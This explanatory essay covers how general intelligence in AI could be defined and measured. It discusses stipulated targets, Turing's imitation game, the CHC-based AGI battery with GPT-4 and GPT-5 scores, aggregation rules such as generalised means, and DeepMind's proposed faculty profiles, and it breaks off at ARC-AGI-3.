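# Measuring progress toward general intelligence with stipulated operational targets

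## Why declare a target instead of defining general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. A chess program only plays chess, whereas an AGI could also draft a contract, plan a journey, find the gap in a proof and learn an unfamiliar card game. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists that definition with many later ones. For years the term was used mostly by a small group of researchers. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) recounts that they adopted it to identify their cause when talk of building thinking machines made a scientist look foolish. AGI has since become a goal of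 large companies, a subject of forecasts and a condition in contracts, but people still disagree about what would count as reaching it.

Three well-known definitions of AGI differ widely. A group of thirty-three researchers defines it as a system that matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, and has built a set of tests based on that definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, so by this standard an AGI would learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

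A bright ten-year-old learns as efficiently as people do, but does not match an educated adult and could not hold most jobs. A fleet of robots and office agents trained on the records of every existing trade might outdo people at most paid work and still need ten thousand practice rounds to learn a card game that the child learns in ten minutes. It would then meet OpenAI's condition and fail Chollet's. Without the robots, whether the system still does "most economically valuable work" depends on how one counts physical work such as nursing and roofing.

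In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) similarly tested a real claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only if AGI means superior performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed on Chollet's approach and on the thirty-three researchers' battery, and it could not be judged on the economic definition because there was too little data on how far AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the individual verdicts are dated because much stronger systems have appeared since. But the verdicts differed because the definitions measure different things, which is still true. Chollet's measure, the thirty-three researchers' battery and Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels are, in Aguilera Briones's words, "three quantities",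 not three estimates of one. OpenAI's definition, which counts paid work, adds another. These would remain different quantities even if a better system scored higher on all of them.

The same thing happened in September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was close with its new model, Astra. Musser asked several people about the claim. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it speeds up the work but lacks a creative spark. Little of this disagreement is about test results. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same pattern in older quarrels, such as the one between Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks language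 models are intelligent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks they are less smart than a cat. Each side uses the word "intelligence" for a different facet of it.

One alternative to defining general intelligence is to name something measurable. A *stipulated target* is a measurable condition that someone declares, for a stated purpose, to stand in for general intelligence. The *contested target* is general intelligence as people ordinarily mean it, and there is no agreed test for when a machine has reached it.

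### Reporting a meaning and choosing one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes descriptive definitions from stipulative ones. A descriptive definition reports what a word already means. A philosopher's definition of "know" is descriptive, so a case where it conflicts with ordinary usage counts as an objection. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning, which need not agree with earlier use. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", a word invented to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, so nobody can object that raimexes are really something else.

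What the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication lies between the two. It replaces a vague concept with a sharper one that keeps the uses that matter for some purpose and drops the others. Biologists went against common usage when they stopped classing whales as fish, because the narrower concept served their research better. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, he wanted the replacement to be more exact than the old concept, similar enough to do its job, fruitful in further inquiry and, other things equal, simple. These are all matters of degree. There is no single correct replacement, and several can coexist for different purposes.

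A stipulated target for AGI is an explication in this sense. People care when a machine reaches it because it is supposed to keep something of the old idea, whereas nobody would care about a pure stipulation like "raimex". Aguilera Briones identifies the two features it has to keep as breadth and the comparison with human beings. The rest of the definition depends on the target's purpose. A regulator who wants early warning should accept a target that is sometimes met too soon, but two companies whose contract changes on the day AGI arrives should not. A forecaster needs a quantity with a measurable trend, whether or not it would be suitable for a contract.

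Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that explication does not solve the original problem and only serves "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many such problems arose from vague language, so nothing is lost when they disappear. His answer only partly applies to AGI. Some of the dispute is about words, but a person who asks whether a machine is as generally capable as people usually wants to know about jobs, dependence, or danger, and a more precise question can fail to address those concerns.

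Proponents of a definition of AGI rarely say whether they are stipulating a meaning or describing how the term is already used. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) is an exception. It presents its definition as a stipulation, chosen because it can guide design and allow assessment, and disclaims any attempt to capture what the term has always meant. More often, as Aguilera Briones observes, a stipulation is presented as a description. This becomes a problem when a system meets the definition. If a company declares that AGI means scoring 90 per cent on a certain exam and its model scores 91, the result establishes only the model's score on that exam. To conclude anything more, the company needs an argument that the exam was a good proxy for general intelligence.

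### Defining by measuring

An *operational definition* gives the procedure by which something is measured. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, made the idea famous. His experiments produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant when no instrument could measure it. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length, which surveyors measure on a field with a ruler and astronomers measure to the moon by timing a beam of light there and back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman held that two procedures strictly make two concepts, which ought to have two names. He allowed a single name where both procedures apply and their results agree, but only as a practical convenience. By that standard, the educated adult, the worker and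 the efficient learner should not share the name AGI until someone has shown that their measurements agree.

Psychologists had reached the same idea a little earlier. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed a wider one, though later readers often take the line as a dismissal of the whole subject. He also wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, because "intelligence" ordinarily means so much more.

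Boring was responding to a public misreading of US Army tests, which had put the average American's "mental age" at about fourteen. People took this to mean that the nation had the minds of adolescents. Boring replied that the figure held only for intelligence as the tests test it. That capacity stops growing in the teens, much as height stops a few years later, while skill and knowledge keep growing through adult life. Some competent army surgeons also scored low. The confusion came from what the score was called, not from any miscounting.

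The army scores raised a question of *construct validity*, which is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is named after. A model that saw a medical exam's questions during training may answer all of them correctly, but it would be rash to treat that score as a measure of medical knowledge. Researchers can check by testing whether the score predicts other things that should go along with the ability, such as success on new questions or in treating patients. Boring proposed a version of this check, correlating test results with achievement elsewhere.

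Declaring a target differs from defining general intelligence only if the concept means more than its test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a strict operationalist who equates intelligence with the test score makes the test valid by definition, which leaves nothing to check. Philosophers have largely given up strict operationalism. Psychologists kept a milder version, in which an operational definition is a provisional tool for studying something the researcher does not yet fully understand. Stipulated targets for AGI are most defensible when people use them that way.

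### Why the argument over the word does not end

Vagueness may not be the only obstacle to a definition of general intelligence that everybody accepts. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave reasons to doubt that certain words, including art and democracy, will ever have such a definition. He imagined a bowling championship with no points, referees or end of season. Each team has its own style, with one relying on speed and another on direction. The champions are whoever plays the game best, and each team's supporters call their own side "the champions". Even if everyone admits that one team has the most supporters today, the other supporters keep using the word for their own team, because they think the largest group is wrong about how the game should be played.

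For Gallie, an essentially contested concept names a valued achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently without contradicting themselves. What counts as achieving it can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict, and each party knows that others dispute its use of the concept and argues against them. People who use one word for two different things without noticing could appear to meet these conditions too, so Gallie added two more. All parties must trace their use back to a common exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves on the exemplar's achievement.

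AGI meets the earlier conditions fairly well. *General intelligence* is a term of praise, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) attributes disagreement about AGI to conflicting values. It plainly has several parts, which Chollet and OpenAI weight differently. Nguyen notes that what counted as intelligence kept changing as machines mastered tasks that had once seemed hard.

The requirement of a shared exemplar is the hardest for AGI to meet. The human mind is the obvious candidate because the three definitions all refer to people, but they refer to different things about people, and Goertzel, in Musser's article, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Aguilera Briones leaves the matter undecided. If there is no shared exemplar, AGI may be closer to a muddle than to a contested concept like democracy, and Nguyen's suggestion of a separate word for each facet of intelligence ought to help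 a good deal. It would probably end the part of the dispute that comes from people talking past one another, though people would still compete for the name itself while money, prestige and legal rights go with it. AGI seems to meet Gallie's last requirement better, since Chollet's rejection of task performance as the yardstick has at least produced a different kind of test. Overall, the fit is good enough to support Aguilera Briones's prediction that more evidence about what systems can do will not by itself end the argument, but not good enough to prove that the argument can never end.

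Real sports leagues avoid Gallie's predicament by using a points table, a fixed season and referees. A stipulated target applies the same devices to AGI and has the same drawback, since the team at the top of the table may not be the one that played best.

### Turing's replacement

The field's first stipulated target predates the name "artificial intelligence". Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to something like a Gallup poll, which he found absurd, so in the same paragraph he proposed to "replace the question by another, which is closely related to it".

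Turing's replacement is a party game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to work out from their typed answers which is the woman. The woman tries to help, and the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing liked this setup because typed answers separate intellectual from physical abilities, so a machine isn't penalized for lacking skin, and because the questions can cover almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum.

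In Turing's example of his imitation game, the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds before answering an addition problem, and the answer is wrong by a hundred. A machine that added instantly and perfectly would give itself away, so the game rewards resemblance to a person rather than ability. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves as much as ours does. The game measures neither cleanly, because a machine could produce human answers through very different processes and must hide whatever it does better than people. Turing recognized part of this problem. He called it a very strong objection that a machine might think very differently from a man and so play badly, but replied that this need not trouble anyone if some machine played well. Passing would therefore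 be some evidence of intelligence, though failing would show little.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This is a different condition from the comparison with the man, and a machine can meet one without meeting the other. If men fool interrogators 40 per cent of the time, a machine that does so 32 per cent of the time would fulfil Turing's prediction but still do worse than the man it replaced.

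Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But a few lines earlier he had conceded that nobody could abandon it altogether, since opinions would differ on whether his substitute for it was appropriate. Whether the substitute is appropriate is a question of construct validity, the subject of a paper Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published five years later.

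### The parts of a complete target

Turing didn't specify how many interrogators there should be, what makes one average, or who announces the result. Later definitions leave more open. Aguilera Briones points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify at least which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. A target has to specify eight things if two strangers are to apply it to the same system and reach the same verdict. Suppose a research funder wants to know when to review its AI programme, and declares that for this purpose it will treat a system as generally intelligent once it passes a particular exam, invented here as an example.

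| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What the system has to do | 100 tasks each in writing, mathematics, planning and learning an unfamiliar game |
| Human baseline | Which people it is compared with | 200 adults with university degrees |
| Permitted tools | What help the system and the people may use | No internet, no calculator |
| Scoring | What counts as success on one task | One attempt, pass or fail |
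| Aggregation rule | How several scores become one | Plain average of the four percentages |
| Threshold | How high the result must be | Above the people's average |
| Judge | Who marks the work and announces the verdict | A panel with no stake in the outcome |
| Version | Which edition of the tasks and rules applies | Edition 1, published before testing |

The judge and the version can decide the result, even though they look like administrative details. Aguilera Briones argues that if a company profits from a verdict, its interest bears on whether the public should rely on its test, even though the test may well be sound. And if somebody can change the threshold after seeing the scores, it doesn't work as a threshold.

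The people score 75 in writing, 60 in mathematics, 70 in planning and 75 in the new game, an average of 70. The system scores 95, 90, 80 and 35, an average of 75, and passes.

If only the aggregation rule changed, so that the system had to match the people in every area, it would fail because its score of 35 in the new game is far below their 75. If the rule remained a plain average but calculators were allowed, the people's mathematics score would rise to 84 while the system's stayed the same. The people would then average 76, and the system would fail by a point. Under the original rules, the system could also fail if the writing tasks had leaked onto the internet before its training and the funder issued Edition 2 with new ones. If its writing score then dropped from 95 to 70, its average would fall to 68.75, and the unchanged system would fail. The earlier pass would still count for Edition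 1, but readers could use it only if the funder had printed the edition number next to the result.

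## How can a battery of tests become one score for general intelligence?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a real target of the same kind as the funder's invented exam. It requires a system to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its abilities. The thirty-three researchers who wrote it include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the tests. Graders work through a battery of tasks and add up a score from 0 to 100, where 100 counts as AGI.

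The target covers cognitive ability. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skill, and they do not offer the score as a forecast of automation or profit, so a system could reach 100 and still fall short of OpenAI's economic definition. Conversely, they point out that the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

### The theory behind the domains

The battery takes its divisions from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, which psychologists derived from factor analysis of people's test scores. In factor analysis, researchers give many different tests to many people and calculate how closely each pair of tests correlates. People who know many words also tend to know many facts, for instance, so tests of vocabulary and general knowledge form a cluster. A *factor* is an unobserved quantity that would account for such a cluster. In 1904 Charles Spearman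 noticed that scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and proposed a single factor, *g*, for general intelligence. In people, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Later psychologists wanted more detail than one factor could give. Raymond Cattell and John Horn separated fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from acquired knowledge. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed the accumulated studies and arranged abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle and narrow ones such as memory span at the bottom. McGrew combined the two schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) list of sixteen broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces. Since the late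 1990s, publishers of almost all major clinical intelligence tests have moved towards CHC designs.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this scheme into ten domains for a system without a body. Borrowing it has an advantage, as Aguilera Briones points out. Psychologists drew up the structure before anyone argued about whether language models are AGI, so a company cannot quietly drop memory from the list after finding that its model lacks it. But people chose the adapted tests, the weights and the rules for certifying a result later, for AI, and the evidence behind CHC does not support those choices.

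### How graders award the points

Each domain carries 10 of the 100 points. The table gives the results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Domain | Some of what graders test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, long documents, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
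| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, pattern puzzles, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story, a face or an instruction days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and mentally rotating images | 0 | 4 |
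| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, following a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting and pointing quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The graders divide each domain's 10 points among smaller tests and score most of them by thresholds. For science, a system gets one point if it earns the top mark in the American Advanced Placement exam for physics, chemistry or biology, and two points if it does so in two of these subjects. A top mark in the third adds nothing, because the aim is to check for a decent knowledge of science. For induction, the graders use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. A system gets no points for scoring below the human median, one point for scoring between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points for scoring above that. The graders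 run the test once with pictures and once with descriptions in words, so it is worth up to four points.

Thresholds make the total score move in jumps. Four points in the retrieval domain depend on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a system must answer from stored knowledge. It earns the points only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent. An improved version that cut this to 6 per cent would be far more reliable but would gain no points. Going from 6 to 4 per cent, a change few users would notice, would then add all four points, as many as GPT-5 earned for the whole of visual processing.

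The tests of long-term storage have the strictest conditions. The graders give the model something new, such as a 3,000-word story, a phone number, an invented cipher or a user's preference for always using the Oxford comma. After what the instructions call 48 hours' worth of experiences, or a week's worth, they open a fresh session and check what the model remembers. They also switch off external tools. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero because their weights don't change after training.

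A long context window, the stretch of text a model can work on at once, hides this gap. If an engineer pastes an entire codebase into it each morning, the model will seem to remember the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They also include searching a database for facts, since it makes up for a model's inability to recall reliably what it learned in training. They would presumably give no credit for a file of saved notes either.

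A score of 100 is harder to reach than the phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests. The battery includes competition algebra, multivariable calculus and a 90th-percentile result on Raven's matrices. The top mark on an Advanced Placement exam puts a student at roughly the 80th percentile of those who take it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, not someone with a college degree. They publish scores for two models but none for a group of adults who took the whole battery, so nobody knows what a typical graduate would score, though it would probably be less than 100.

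The definition does not fix two other parts of a complete target, the judge and the version. Anyone may do the grading, and graders may replace the suggested tests as better ones appear. This keeps the definition useful after a dataset leaks into training data or becomes too easy, but it also means two careful graders can reach different totals for the same model. Nor could they fully repeat the original grading, because Hendrycks and colleagues keep their two sets of Raven's puzzles private. GPT-5's overall score has also changed, from the 58 first announced to 57 in the current table.

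### What the two scores measure

The rise from 27 to 57 came mostly from a few areas. GPT-5 gained 10 points from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not process in this grading. It also gained 7 in on-the-spot reasoning and 6 in mathematics. It gained nothing in long-term storage, retrieval or speed. Khoja (one of the thirty-three) and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, but the remaining points may not be as easy to earn as the first 57.

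The profile is more useful than the total for finding out what went wrong. Khoja and Hiscott report that models do worse than most people on Raven's matrices when the puzzles are given as pictures, but score 15 to 40 points higher when the same puzzles are given in words. GPT-5's two points out of four for induction fit that pattern. It seems to have trouble seeing the puzzle rather than working out the rule. Similarly, an engineer found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when the grid was enlarged without changing its logic, a change people would hardly notice. A grader who recorded only "reasoning: 7" would miss this weakness, and might mistake a later improvement in visual perception for better reasoning.

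Both scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, uses the 2025 table for its machine scores in the ten domains. No later model appears to have a published score, so the 57 describes GPT-5 and should not be taken as a measure of what AI can do today. Whether a newer system would still score zero for long-term storage is an open question.

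### Why a plain average is a choice

Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain the same weight to favour breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 66 if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, but 50 if the three memory domains counted double instead. The first weighting might suit someone who wants a research assistant, and the second someone who wants a colleague who can remember what happened last week.

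The division into domains is also a choice, though a less visible one. McGrew's list of sixteen abilities has long-term storage and retrieval as a single entry, whereas the battery treats them as two domains. If the graders merged them, GPT-5 would have 4 points out of 20 for memory, or 20 per cent, and its average over nine equal domains would be 61 per cent, without any change in its test results.

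A plain average always lets a strength in one domain make up for a failure in another, so ten extra points in mathematics cancel ten missing points in memory. But Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power, and Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. If this is right, adding up the domain scores is the wrong way to combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system with a total of 90 and a zero for long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

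Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different aggregation rule. It starts from a family of averages called the generalised mean:

AGI_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of domains, s_i is the score in domain i, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, and as p approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

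Suppose a system scores 0.6 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 0.54. For p = 0.5, the square roots of the ten scores average about 0.697, and squaring that gives a mean of about 0.49. The geometric mean is 0, because any product that includes a zero is zero. A second system that scores 0.54 in every domain has the same arithmetic mean, but its mean stays at 0.54 for every value of p.

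Fourati does not pick one value of p. The proposed score is the average height of the curve as p runs from −1 to 1, which one finds by integrating:

AGI_AUC = (1/2) ∫ AGI_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The answer is again 0.54 for the even system, but about 0.21 for the uneven one because its curve is zero for half of the range and rises to 0.54 over the other half. Fourati applied this method to the published domain scores, using the earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.

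| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 has a zero for long-term storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. It is reported as 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth of a full score to keep the calculation from failing. With a floor of one thousandth, the mean would be 31. The floor matters much less to the integrated score, which would be about 22 with a true zero.

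However, small improvements near zero have a very large effect on the integrated score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for long-term storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three points to 61, while its integrated score would rise from 24 to about 55. Even a storage score of 1 per cent, which would be useless in practice, would raise the integrated score to about 36. The measure is therefore good for exposing a missing ability, but of little use for judging how far the system has got once that ability is barely present.

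Fourati offers one piece of outside evidence for the stricter score. Two versions of GPT-5 solved about 18 and 10 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which are designed to be new to the system. Those results are closer to GPT-5's stricter score of 24 than to its arithmetic mean of 58. GPT-4's stricter score of 7 is close to its 6 per cent on a different test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This evidence is weak because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the puzzles are, and an easier set would have matched the arithmetic mean just as well.

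The better argument for a strict rule is that some abilities depend on others. Working memory limits reasoning in people, and an assistant that forgets every conversation cannot learn a job. But not every domain limits the others. A deaf adult might get full marks in nine domains and none for auditory processing. The arithmetic mean would be 90, which plainly describes that person's general intelligence better than the integrated score, which would be below 40. Because a rule that suits memory can fail for hearing, no single value of p, or single range of values, can be right for all ten domains.

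Strict rules are also much more sensitive than a plain average to how the domains are divided. Fourati recalculated the domains from their smaller tests by geometric mean, and GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70 per cent to 19, or to 5 without the official weights. Its auditory processing score fell from 60 per cent to almost nothing, because it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. Finer divisions produce more zeros, and merging domains can remove them. If storage and retrieval were a single memory domain, GPT-5's true geometric mean over nine domains would be 54 instead of 0. A strict rule therefore needs a stronger justification for its domain boundaries than a plain average does.

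### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's researchers avoid choosing an average by not computing a total score. Their approach goes back to Levels of AGI, a framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at the company proposed in 2023. It places systems on a grid by performance, graded in stages against percentiles of human ability, and by generality, the range of tasks over which that performance holds. A chess program that beats every human player ranks at the top for performance but low for generality. The grid replaced a single threshold for AGI with a series of stages, but it did not specify which tasks should count or how to test them.

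Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They draw on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science broadly, as well as the study of how people's scores differ, and name ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

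The list overlaps less than expected with the thirty-three researchers' domains, given that both groups set out to map human cognition. Mathematics is a domain in the 2025 battery but not a separate faculty on this list. The list includes attention and metacognition, which have no domains of their own in the battery. Burnell and colleagues also leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to record it. Dropping speed from the 2025 battery would raise GPT-5's average from 57 to 60.

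The proposed test has three steps. First, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. These tasks should be held out, meaning that nobody has published them and no model can have trained on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, which is a more definite human baseline than "a well-educated adult". Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. The same system can get very different results when it repeats a task, so a small difference between two profiles may mean nothing.

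This design fixes a weakness of the 2025 battery, which compares models with thresholds its designers chose. But it is still mostly a plan. The profiles in the 2026 framework describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues think existing public tests are not good enough to produce profiles of real systems.

Leaving out the total does not remove the problem of aggregation either. Testers still have to combine results from many tasks into a single number for each faculty. Anyone who wants to conclude from a profile that a system is generally intelligent also needs a rule for combining the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median in all ten as one that matches at least half of the sample. The weakest faculty determines whether a system meets that condition, just as it determines the score in Fourati's formula when p approaches minus infinity.

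Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would. A system that scores above the median in every faculty is therefore already more evenly capable than a typical adult. Since most people fall below the median in something, one such score does not show that a system lacks human generality. A score far below the median, in a faculty that nearly everyone has, is much better evidence that it does.

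The two approaches also differ in what they test. Burnell and colleagues want to assess the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to judge memory by how well the system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. An assistant that writes notes to itself and reads them the next day might do well on their memory tasks and still get zero for long-term storage in the 2025 battery. They recognise that including tools creates a difficulty. If the system can look up the answers, a test of historical knowledge measures only its ability to search, and the score depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that controls what it can see, remember and do. Giving the people in the sample the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but it does not settle whether the score measures the ability of the model or of its tools.

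Google opened a contest on Kaggle, its site for data-science competitions, to get the missing tests made. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the contest on 17 March 2026. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had until 16 April to design tests and try them on a selection of leading models. The prizes came to $200,000, half for the best two entries in each of the five tracks and half for the best four overall, with results due on 1 June. Such entries can supply tasks, but a winning test would still have to be given to a representative sample of people, which is the expensive part, before it could place any system on the human scale.

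### Does a theory about people apply to machines?

CHC is a theory of how people differ from one another, and the factor analysis behind it cannot detect an ability that everyone in the sample has to the same degree. Nearly all healthy adults can remember that they met somebody yesterday, so testing this does little to distinguish one adult from another, but it did distinguish GPT-5 from them. Hendrycks and colleagues also added tests for hallucination, planning and understanding other people's beliefs without naming a corresponding narrow CHC ability. These additions make the battery better suited to machines, but they also mean that CHC's prestige applies to only part of it.

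A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a short test because people's abilities are correlated. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards will probably also do fairly well at reasoning. But a computer program can reverse digits perfectly and do nothing else. Krakauer points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to these correlations, not to the number of things someone can do. The thirty-three researchers count abilities, so their score measures something different from *g*, even though the theory they borrow has *g* at the top.

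Krakauer looks for the same correlations among AI models, but a set of models is a poor substitute for a population of people. Developers build each model to improve on the last one, so later models do better on every test, which makes any two tests correlate. The models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies train them with well-known tests in mind. In Krakauer's small sample, the pattern of correlations changed within a few years as developers changed their methods, so it is too unstable to serve for models as CHC does for people. According to Krakauer, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on twelve tests, concluded that the scores reflect achievement, much like acquired knowledge, and found little sign of fluid reasoning.

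Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict how people do on other mental tasks, but that the same need not hold for AI. They say this is why they weight the domains equally, to stay neutral about which abilities matter most in a machine. They treat Raven's matrices as a test of abstract reasoning, not as a stand-in for overall intelligence. Their reason for using human abilities is that people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

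That reply is a fair defence of the battery as a checklist. If the target is parity with an educated adult, a list of what adults can do is the right place to start, even if a machine's abilities divide differently. The reply is a weaker defence of the total score, because equal weighting is a judgment that speed matters as much as reasoning. And if results in one domain don't predict results in others, each score is evidence of little beyond performance on the tasks the graders set.

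*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates several uses of a score, each of which needs its own evidence. Describing a result, as in "GPT-5 earned 57 points", requires only honest scoring. Treating the 57 as a measure of an ability requires evidence of construct validity, and comparing different families of models requires evidence that the test items mean the same thing for each. Predicting how a system will perform at work requires checking the prediction on new cases. In one such check, researchers ranked language models by questionnaires designed for people, but the order did not match the models' behaviour on corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism it ran the opposite way. Those questionnaires did not test the ten domains, but the result shows that a test that works well for people can give misleading results for machines.

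Some critics go further and reject human categories altogether. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) tested recent models on four CHC abilities and concluded that applying the theory to them is a category error. The evidence is poor and rests on a disagreement between two ways of marking the same answers. Under the stricter one, a model asked about the capital of France fails if it replies with a full sentence instead of the single word "Paris". Yet on the knowledge questions, the same method gave every model full marks, while a more lenient AI judge gave them between 25 and 62 per cent. The abstract describes the strict scores for knowledge as both close to zero and perfect. Faulty marking explains all this more simply than an unbridgeable gap between human and machine minds.

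Burnell and colleagues take a more moderate position. They think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities no human list includes. Some machines already take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, or perceive distance with lasers. They note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They hypothesize that a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would stop a system from doing some things most people can do, but they say researchers still have to test this against performance on real tasks.

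## What follows when an AI system reaches the declared target?

No published score comes close to 100 on the thirty-three researchers' battery. On another stipulated target, ARC-AGI-3, AI systems went from almost zero to a full score within eight months in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet started with Mike Knoop, now runs the series.

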